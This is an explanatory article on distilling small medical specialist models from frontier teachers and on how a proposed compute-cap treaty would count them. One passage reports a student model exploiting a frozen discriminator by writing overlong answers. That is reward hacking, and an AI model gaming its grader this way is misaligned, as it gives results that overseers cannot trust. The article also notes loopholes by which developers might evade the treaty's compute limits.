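# Training small scientific and medical AI models on the output of frontier models under a compute cap

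## Compute caps, specialist models and frontier teachers

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. People who propose such caps mostly fear that ever larger general-purpose models will become too capable to control. A cap would also mean losing any help that larger models might have given in finding drugs, materials and treatments. One suggested way to keep part of that benefit is to train small models, which stay under the cap, for single fields such as kidney medicine or organic chemistry. A much larger general model acts as their teacher by writing the explanations, reasoning and practice problems they are trained on.

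The suggestion's value depends on whether small models of this sort become capable enough to matter, and whether anyone can keep making and maintaining them without the larger models.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers as the model processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and a run's training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip makers measure a processor's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

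For most language models a simple estimate does the job:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

C is the training compute in FLOP. The 6 covers two passes through the network for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes an early statement of this estimate. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the estimate to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A single A100 at full speed would need almost 400 weeks for that, so developers run hundreds or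 thousands of chips at once.

The estimate is rough, and the European Commission accepts figures within 30 per cent. It fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For small models, the result also depends on whether the parameter count includes the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers and makes up a large share of the model. The 2020 paper left the table out, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted it, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving it out biases estimates for small models in particular. This error would rarely decide whether a model falls under a cap, but it can distort comparisons between small models.

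### Why proposals use FLOP as a stand-in for danger

Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability because the two have tended to rise together and because they can find out how much compute was used. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Capability tests have neither advantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

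Some of the researchers most in favour of compute thresholds would not use them as caps. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to work as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, with other tests deciding what restrictions follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap would use it. European law uses compute as a filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has duties of notification, testing and security, but may argue that the model is less capable than its compute would imply. The AI company Cohere (2024) goes further and questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular level of compute.

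Training on a teacher's output further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Much of what such a model can do comes from computation that somebody else used to train the teacher. Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent, while o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to "think" before answering, scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that this extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's original training, though OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o.

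If a modest amount of well-chosen training improves a model this much, a small specialist might be much more capable than its FLOP count suggests. The same evidence weakens the case that a low count makes a model safe, so a supporter of caps who uses it to argue for specialists also has to accept that it counts somewhat against the cap.

### What a cap would leave legal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By the estimate above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the cap. They describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The draft also has other thresholds and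 counting rules, and it allows exemptions for some uses, including medical technology.

The draft treaty would let existing models stay in use, so today's large models would remain available as teachers for specialist models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, models below the 10^24 cap could catch up with older ones above it and perhaps replace them as teachers. But the draft would also restrict the research behind the trend, because it aims to stop general capability from advancing through either more compute or better methods.

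A looser version of the same idea is "Tool AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, last revised 2025) would rule out systems that combine three properties, which the essay's website lists as high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy (the ability to act without human direction). Systems with one of these properties, or two under careful management, could continue. These could include a Go-playing program that is highly capable but narrow, and a general question-answering system that doesn't act on its own. In the ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects companies under a compute cap to invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. Biologists, chemists and medical researchers would get powerful tools and make the discoveries themselves.

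Aguirre thinks that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" this way, though he grants that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. His case rests mainly on how much today's systems can already do. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show what a small specialist model can do, or how one would keep improving after the general models stopped. He also wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, because users can strip out the safeguards. Such restrictions might well leave hospitals and universities with fewer models to download and adapt.

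The idea of getting safe specialists from a riskier general system is older than today's language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagined compressing a superintelligent system into the smallest program that could still learn, then teaching each copy a single subject. One copy might be brilliant at designing hypersonic aircraft but know nothing about politics. Drexler used "distillation" to mean removing knowledge while keeping the ability to learn. The term now means nearly the opposite, which is training a small model to take on knowledge and habits from a large model's output.

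### The vocabulary in one medical case

Suppose a group of kidney doctors wants a model that helps diagnose disorders of the body's salt and water balance. They begin with an 8-billion-parameter *base model*, a general language model that a company has pretrained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and released for download. It writes fluent prose and can answer some medical questions, but it is unreliable on hard cases.

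The doctors then use a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, as the *teacher*. They give it the case of a confused man with a lung tumour. His blood sodium is very low and his blood is too dilute, yet his urine is concentrated. He is neither dehydrated nor swollen with fluid, and his thyroid and adrenal glands work normally. The teacher's output is that his body is making too much antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys retain water.

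Before answering, the model writes out its steps, called the *reasoning trace*. It first notes that dilute blood should lead to dilute urine, so the patient's concentrated urine means the kidneys must be retaining water they should be shedding. It then writes that normal fluid volume argues against heart failure and dehydration, and that normal glands rule out two similar conditions. Finally, it adds that certain lung tumours release the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

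The doctors can also ask the teacher to invent patients, with test results and questions. *Synthetic data* is any training text that a model has written, so it includes these invented cases as well as the teacher's traces and answers. When a case has a confirmed diagnosis, the doctors can use it as a *verifier*, a check that lets them discard traces that reach the wrong diagnosis.

Next the doctors train the base model further on the cases, traces and answers until it produces similar ones itself. The model is called the *student* while it learns from the teacher's output, and a *specialist* once it is finished and adapted to one field. The whole procedure is called *distillation*. Some writers use that word only for training the student to copy the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. In the wider sense, it also includes training on written answers, explanations and invented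 problems. Training on written output is usually the practical choice for a medical specialist built with a commercial teacher.

This last step takes little compute. If the doctors collect 100,000 cases of 1,000 tokens each, the student trains on 100 million tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One A100 at its rated speed would finish in under four and a half hours. Pretraining the base model on 20 trillion tokens took 200,000 times as much compute. A cap therefore mainly restricts training base models and teachers, and hardly affects fine-tuning a specialist once both exist.

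### Scientific models that need no language teacher

Some of the most admired scientific AI was not distilled from a frontier model. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over several decades, along with databases of related sequences. Its developers also added some of its own confident predictions to the training set, but it did not learn from a language model. AI weather models likewise learn from records of past weather.

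AlphaFold's success is good evidence that narrow models can be valuable with limited compute. But it is poor evidence that a small language model can learn clinical judgement from a larger model's explanations, because AlphaFold learned mainly from laboratory measurements of proteins. The two kinds of model also have different prospects under a cap, since a protein model can improve as laboratories measure more proteins, whether or not anyone trains a larger language model.

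Compute rules differ in whether they treat specialist models separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU guidelines don't class a weather forecaster trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as "general-purpose" if it lacks broad abilities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a flat limit, which would apply to that model unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption.

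### Three measures of strength

A claim that a specialist model is "strong" can rest on different kinds of evidence. The most common is *examination accuracy*, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key. It is easy to measure and compare across models. But an exam question includes every relevant finding and lists the right answer among the options, and guessing among five options scores 20 per cent on average. Some questions may also have been in the training text.

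*Sound reasoning* means that each step is true and that the steps support the conclusion. In the sodium case, a student model might name the right hormone only because the words "lung tumour" appear in the question. It would get full marks in an exam, but a doctor reading the trace would see that it never mentions adrenal failure, which can cause the same findings and needs different treatment. Measuring soundness therefore takes expert time or a reliable automatic check. Even a flawless trace leaves some doubt, because the text a model writes may not match the process that produced its answer.

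Studies can also measure *usefulness on real tasks*. On a hospital ward, the adrenal test may be missing from the notes, and a useful model would request it and warn that raising the sodium too quickly can injure the brain. The relevant evidence is whether doctors make better decisions with the model than without it or, in a chemistry laboratory, whether the proposed reaction works. Such studies are slow and expensive, so the literature has far fewer of them than exam scores. They bear most directly on the case for specialists under a cap, because the benefits at stake are treatments and discoveries.

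### Four kinds of teacher dependence

Teacher dependence is the extent to which making or maintaining a specialist model requires a stronger model. People who disagree about it are often thinking of different kinds of dependence.

The mildest is a *one-time inheritance of data*. The kidney doctors collect their 100,000 cases, store the files and train the student. If the teacher's owner switches the teacher off the next day, the student still works, and another group can train a different student on the same files. The larger model is needed only to produce the files, so losing it afterwards has no effect, at least until the files go out of date.

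The training cases will go out of date or turn out to be too narrow. A new drug may disturb patients' sodium levels in an unfamiliar way, or the doctors may want to extend the model to children. If the doctors return to the teacher for fresh cases each time, they need *continuing access for new data*. The old teacher may still be good enough, but it has to be running, affordable and legally open to this use. A change in the owner's terms of service could end the arrangement even if the teacher itself hadn't changed.

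Specialists *need newer and better teachers* when the old teacher is what limits them. If the teacher misunderstands a rare disorder, ten thousand more traces from it will mostly repeat the misunderstanding. In such cases, specialists improve only as fast as frontier models do, and a cap that stops frontier models from improving also stops the specialists. Doctors, experiments and verifiers might supply the missing knowledge instead. How far they can do so is probably the most important open question about the scheme.

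The last kind is *indirect use through base models and graders*, which a project can have without knowing it. Microsoft's small model phi-4 learned in large part from text that GPT-4o, a stronger model, helped to generate. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, an unusually high proportion. If a hospital fine-tuned phi-4 only on its own doctors' notes, the resulting specialist model would still depend partly on GPT-4o's output. Epoch AI also reports that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Graders can create the same dependence. In some training methods, the student attempts a problem many times while a separate model scores the attempts. If that scorer is a frontier model, or learned from one, the student depends on the frontier model even when people supplied every case and answer.

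## How a specialist is trained on a teacher's output

Some training methods need the teacher only until its output is saved, while others need it to run alongside the student until training ends.

### One question through the pipeline

The kidney doctors' sodium case can illustrate the pipeline that Huang, Wu and colleagues built in *m1* (2025). They started with about 196,000 questions from public medical exams and research collections. They tested two general language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on every question and dropped any that either model got right as too easy, which left 37,000. Suppose the sodium question is among them because both models incorrectly answered heart failure.

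Next they gave each question to a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone can download, and asked for a detailed solution (a trace) ending in a definite answer. They compared that answer with the exam key and discarded the trace if the two differed. In the sodium case, they would keep a trace that ends in "too much antidiuretic hormone" and discard one that ends in "adrenal failure". About 23,000 questions remained, so the teacher failed on more than a third of the set.

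Developers call this use of a verifier *rejection sampling*. A developer can also ask the teacher again when its first answer is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) started with four samples per problem, used up to 64 for problems the teacher kept missing, and obtained a correct trace for 1,363 of 1,373 problems.

Asking the teacher again is riskier with multiple-choice questions. A teacher guessing at random among five options has a 59 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in four tries, and the filter would then keep a worthless trace. Rejection sampling also removes the questions that the teacher never answers correctly, which may well be the ones where a specialist most needs help.

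Huang and colleagues then formatted each surviving example as a question, reasoning and an answer, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on all 23,000. They also picked 1,000 examples that balanced the medical specialties and question sources, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model on those. They tested the students on new questions, some from the same exams and others from sources with a different style, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

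### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the method that gave distillation its name, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities rather than its written answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes this method, which builds on earlier work by Rich Caruana.

A network first gives every possible output a raw score, its logit. For a language model, the outputs are the tokens that could come next. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

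pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens.

Suppose the teacher has written "the most likely cause is" and can continue only with excess hormone, adrenal failure or heart failure, which have logits of 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. At T = 4 they are 57, 27 and 16 per cent. The order hasn't changed, but the student now gets a clear signal that adrenal failure is the second most likely cause, which an exam key wouldn't provide.

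The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same temperature. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the student gives low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability. Hinton and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. It differs from the KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so training on either changes the student in the same way.

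Where they also knew the correct answers, they combined two losses:

L = (1 − w) × T² × L(teacher) + w × L(answer)

L(teacher) is the cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities, L(answer) is the cross-entropy with the correct answer at temperature T = 1, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A fairly small w generally gave the best results. The factor T² compensates for the corrections from softened probabilities, which shrink in proportion to 1/T². Without it, changing T would change the balance between the two losses.

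"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits that shows how much a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities. A large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Every 3 was then removed from the student's training images. After a single number that controlled how readily the student answered "3" was adjusted, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. The result suggests that a student can learn something about cases missing from its own training set, though recognising digits is very different from kidney medicine.

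Google trains its medical models with a version of this method. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student on the cross-entropy within that sample. They added teachers that specialise in medical domains to a large general teacher.

Google can do this because it owns the teachers. Computing the loss requires the teacher's probabilities at every position in the text, which are available only to someone who runs the model or buys a service that returns them. Researchers call access to such internal outputs "white-box" and access to text alone "black-box." *SODA* (2026) describes black-box access as the practical reality with proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The teacher and student should also split text into the same tokens. Otherwise their probabilities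 refer to different tokens and are hard to compare, as Chi, Wu and colleagues point out in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025).

### Training on the teacher's text

With text alone, developers fine-tune the student to predict what the teacher wrote, one token at a time:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

N is the number of tokens in the teacher's output, yₜ is the token at position t, and cₜ is everything before it, including the question. The term q(yₜ | cₜ) is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. A token assigned 90 per cent adds about 0.1 to the sum before averaging, while one assigned 1 per cent adds about 4.6 and makes training change the student much more.

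Huang and colleagues trained this way. The method works through an ordinary paid interface, as long as the provider shows the trace as well as the answer. If the provider hides the trace, the student can still learn from answers and from any explanation the teacher writes on request.

Each token the teacher writes is a random draw from its probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that training on this text has the same objective as training on the probabilities, though the student learns more slowly. If the teacher gives an incorrect diagnosis of adrenal failure a 5 per cent chance, about one trace in twenty will reach it. Rejection sampling then deletes those traces, which tends to make the student surer of the answer than the teacher was. That may raise the student's exam score, but a doctor would probably prefer a model that keeps the teacher's uncertainty.

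The choice of teacher also matters. *MedPsy* (2026) compares Baichuan-M3 (235 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Baichuan-M3 averaged 74.8 per cent on seven medical tests and GPT-OSS 72.7, though GPT-OSS was slightly ahead on two of them. The developers then trained 4-billion-parameter students on the same 170,000 prompts, varying only the source of the answers. A student trained on answers from both teachers did not score midway between students that had one teacher each. *MedPsy* attributes this to a less coherent training signal, so collecting traces from every available model may be worse than choosing one good teacher.

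### Explanations, corrections and invented cases

Where people have already written questions and answers, the teacher can supply the explanations. In *MedThink*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter 68,000 Chinese medical exam questions down to 13,887. A 72-billion-parameter teacher wrote an explanation of the medical knowledge behind each answer, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the result. The student then answered the training questions. For each one it got wrong, the teacher wrote a chain of reasoning that led to the right answer, and the student was fine-tuned a second time on these corrections.

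As Su and colleagues describe it, the procedure treats the teacher's answer as correct, so a student whose answer differs from a mistaken teacher's is corrected towards the mistake. Checking against the examiners' key would avoid this. The corrections also require the teacher at a later stage than the explanations do, because the student has to train once before anyone knows which questions it gets wrong.

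The teacher can also write the questions. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on 9,809 question-and-answer pairs about synthetic patient records and on 33,882 health questions from a synthetic collection. Its synthetic laboratory reports came from a program that fills in templates, which doesn't require a teacher.

Invented cases can cover disorders that rarely appear in exam collections, but they have no confirmed diagnosis to check against. The kidney doctors could choose the diagnosis first and ask the teacher to write a patient who has it, which gives them an intended diagnosis to check against. But if the teacher misunderstands the disorder, the invented patient will have the wrong test results, and the trace will be consistent with them.

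### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also grade the student's repeated attempts at a question. In reinforcement learning, each attempt gets a score, the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, give the common formula for turning rewards into corrections:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

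Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is its *advantage*, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all the answers to that question. If two of four answers to the sodium question are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the student is penalized for a good remark about the thyroid if the final diagnosis is wrong.

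For exam questions, developers can assign these rewards using the answer key, without the teacher. The teacher becomes useful for open-ended work, such as advice to a worried patient. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several ways to get a reward from a teacher that returns only text. The teacher can score answers in words, or the developers can build a rubric for each question.

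Chi and colleagues found a way to do it without calling the teacher during training. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts and trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell these from the student's answers. The discriminator's loss for each pair is

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

D is the discriminator's score, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student trains to raise its own score. As the student improves, the discriminator trains on the student's new answers too, while the teacher's answers stay the same.

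The discriminator had to be updated during training. When it was frozen, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas training with an updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. On a test of general conversation judged by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary training on the teacher's text and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. This is promising for anyone who has only an archive of the teacher's output, but it doesn't mean that the student knew as much as GPT-5-Chat, because the test measured how good the replies looked to another language model. None of the four test sets was medical.

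### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on a teacher's text learns to continue from good beginnings that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training contains no examples of how to continue from there, and errors build up over a long trace.

On-policy distillation closes this gap by letting the student write while the teacher scores each token ("on-policy" means that the text comes from the student in its current state). The score is

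aₜ = log p(yₜ | cₜ) − log q(yₜ | cₜ)

This time yₜ is a token the student wrote and cₜ is everything before it. The teacher's probability for that token is p, and the student's is q. Suppose the student gives the word "heart" a probability of 30 per cent and writes that normal fluid volume "suggests heart failure". If the teacher gives "heart" 1 per cent, the score is log(0.01/0.30), or −3.4, and training makes the word less likely there. If the student gives a word 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 80 per cent, the score is +0.5 and training makes the word more likely.

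Averaged over the student's own writing, −aₜ equals the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which swaps the positions of the student and teacher. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that the forward version trains the student to cover everything to which the teacher gives a reasonable probability, while the reverse version penalizes the student for writing things the teacher rates as unlikely. With the reverse version, the student can therefore settle on one plausible answer and drop the others, especially when the teacher is uncertain. In the sodium case, it could drop adrenal failure from the list of possible diagnoses. Developers can choose which version to use, since *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) treats that decision as separate from the choice of who writes the text.

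Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solved it as an arithmetic problem and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its worst scores at the start of the phrases that led to the error. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from what came before. The scoring therefore corrects reasoning where it goes wrong, which a single reward can't do, but it measures agreement with the teacher rather than truth.

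The method also takes little computation, because the teacher only has to read the student's text once, which requires much less than writing its own. The developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, report that on-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition from 55 to 74 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 68 per cent.

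Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how widely developers now use distillation. Several train a separate expert for each field from the same base model, usually through reinforcement learning, and then merge the experts into one student. Their teachers are mostly no larger than the student. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) applies this method to models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that check other systems' medical answers for danger. The students first trained on written demonstrations, then wrote their own judgements under the supervision of one teacher for medical risk and six experts in tasks such as calculation and reading laboratory reports.

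Teachers can be small in other medical work too. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) includes an experiment in which one 4-billion-parameter model teaches another to reason about medicine. *Med-OPD* (2026) gives the teacher the correct answer along with the medical image and the question, so the teacher has an advantage that doesn't come from its size. Teachers of both kinds could be legal under a compute cap. But a small teacher still needs a source for its advantage, and it may itself depend indirectly on a larger model.

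The method has two practical limits. Wang and colleagues found that students improved quickly and then stalled or got worse, particularly when teacher and student came from different model families. The teacher also has to keep scoring new text throughout training, because the student's writing changes with every update.

Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, tried to remove this second limit. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's text as usual, then had it write answers to a set of prompts. They ran the teacher over those answers once, stored the probability it gave each token, and used the stored numbers for the rest of the training. In mathematics and programming, this roughly matched training with a live teacher, and with an 8-billion-parameter student it cut the compute from 120 GPU-hours to 30.

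Wu and colleagues found that the scores had to come from the same teacher that wrote the original training text. Using two different teachers worsened results whether the scores were stored or computed live. Their analysis also shows that stored scores become less accurate as training moves the student further from the version that wrote the answers. The stored scores are therefore specific to one student, and a group that wants to train a different base model would have to get new scores from the teacher.

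### What each method needs

| Method | What the teacher must supply | When | If the teacher disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | Token probabilities, from its weights or a service that returns them | While developers prepare the data | Works from stored probabilities |
| Training on traces and answers | Visible text | While developers prepare the data | Works from an archive |
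| Explanations for labelled questions | Visible text | While developers prepare the data | Works from an archive |
| Corrections of the student's errors | Visible text | After the student's first round of training | Existing corrections still work, but a new student gets none |
| Invented problems and cases | Visible text | While developers prepare the data | Works from an archive |
| Teacher as grader | Scores or written judgements | Throughout training | Stops, unless an answer key or another grader takes over |
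| Discriminator as grader | Visible text | Before training | Works from an archive |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities for the student's text | Throughout training | Stops |
| On-policy distillation with stored scores | Token probabilities for the student's text | Once, after the first round of fine-tuning | Works for that student only |

The last column assumes that only the teacher's owner has a copy of it. A hospital that has downloaded the weights of an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can use every method in the table for as long as it has the hardware to run the model and the law allows it.

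## How compute rules count a distilled model

Whether a distilled specialist model is legal depends on which computations the law counts. The kidney doctors' model required four: someone pretrained the base model, someone trained the teacher, the teacher generated the traces, and the doctors fine-tuned the student. Any plausible rule counts the fine-tuning. Rule writers disagree about the other three, and under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, counting the teacher's training can be enough to make the specialist illegal.

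### The compute behind one specialist

Suppose the doctors collect 100,000 traces of 2,000 tokens each, twice as long as in the earlier example, and train the 8-billion-parameter student on the whole set three times. The student processes 600 million tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, that takes

6 × 8 billion × 600 million ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP

One A100 at its rated speed would finish in about 26 hours.

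Writing the traces needs only forward passes, so the teacher performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these "active" parameters enter the sum. A teacher with 37 billion of them would need

2 × 37 billion × 200 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

This ignores the work of reading the questions, which are short compared with the traces. If three traces in four reach the wrong diagnosis and the doctors discard them, the teacher has to write 400,000 traces to leave 100,000, and the figure rises to 5.9 × 10^19. The writing then takes about twice as much compute as the training. In general,

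writing ÷ training = Pₜ / (3 × k × n × Pₛ)

Pₜ is the teacher's number of active parameters, Pₛ is the student's number of parameters, k is the share of traces the developers keep, and n is the number of passes over the data. The ratio rises with a larger teacher or a stricter filter and falls with more passes.

As in the earlier example, all of this takes far less compute than pretraining the base model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60,000 times as much as the doctors' fine-tuning. Training the teacher may have taken more. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher, the four computations add up to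 about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the distillation accounts for less than 0.002 per cent of that.

Whether a rule counts the compute used to generate traces therefore makes almost no difference to a single specialist model's total, but how it treats the base model and the teacher's training makes a very large one.

### What the draft treaty counts

The draft treaty has three limits, shown here with the amount of text that each would let an 8-billion-parameter model train on.

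| Limit | Applies to | Effect above the limit | Training text allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban | Just under 21 trillion tokens |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban | About 2.1 trillion tokens |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report and approval | About 210 billion tokens |

Developers would count the actual operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so they couldn't lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

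The draft has no clause on distillation, so how it treats distillation depends on its definition of a training run. Scher and colleagues define this as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating traces with a teacher model doesn't change any model's parameters, so on a plain reading it doesn't count as a training run, however many traces the teacher generates.

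The draft agreement counts the teacher's training as a separate run, so a developer could not train a new teacher above 10^24 FLOP once the agreement was in force. The draft does not add an existing teacher's training compute to the student's total. A developer could therefore train a student on DeepSeek-R1's output without counting the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The definition is harder to apply to on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's text during training. An inspector could reasonably treat the whole loop as one process that optimises parameters, and count the teacher's compute. For 600 million tokens, this would add about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP, far too little to matter for one specialist model.

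The base model is a bigger obstacle, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70 per cent over the limit. If it predates the agreement, the doctors can go on using it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their draft instead uses the 10^23 FLOP limit to restrict how much anyone may change such models. The doctors could repeat their fine-tuning run almost 3,500 times before reaching that limit.

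A new base model would have to be smaller or train on less data. A model with 8 billion parameters could train on just under 21 trillion tokens, and one trained on the full 36 trillion could have about 4.6 billion parameters. The treaty would therefore do little to restrict specialists built on today's base models, but would restrict replacements for those base models much more.

The draft agreement has two problems. First, its articles define post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining, which would apply the 10^23 FLOP limit to new models too, but the accompanying notes describe the limit as applying to models that predate the agreement. Second, the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer might post-train one model five times at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each and argue that every run was legal. Inspectors would probably call this evasion, but a limit on cumulative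 compute would resolve the question better than arguing with them over it.

### Approval, approved techniques and medical exceptions

The doctors' fine-tuning uses about 350 times less compute than the 10^22 monitoring threshold, so they wouldn't have to report it. The total is still more than 100 times below the threshold after adding the compute used to generate the teacher model's output, including all the discarded traces. They could also do the work outside a monitored data centre, because the draft exempts chip clusters with up to the computing power of 16 H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip about three times as fast as the A100.

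A useful new base model would almost certainly need approval. Its developer would have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the training FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. Hospitals might hesitate to put patient records into such a run. The draft allows for this by giving staff supervised access to the data, with logs and protections against copying.

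Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues leave the list to the technical body, so it is unclear whether distillation would be on it. They count data generation and data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, which suggests that the list could cover synthetic data.

The list matters more for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a new 8-billion-parameter base model entirely on text from an old teacher with 37 billion active parameters. Generating just under 21 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the cap, but none of that compute would count towards it. Inspectors would see the text before the run began and could object, but they would have to decide case by case what the FLOP count leaves out.

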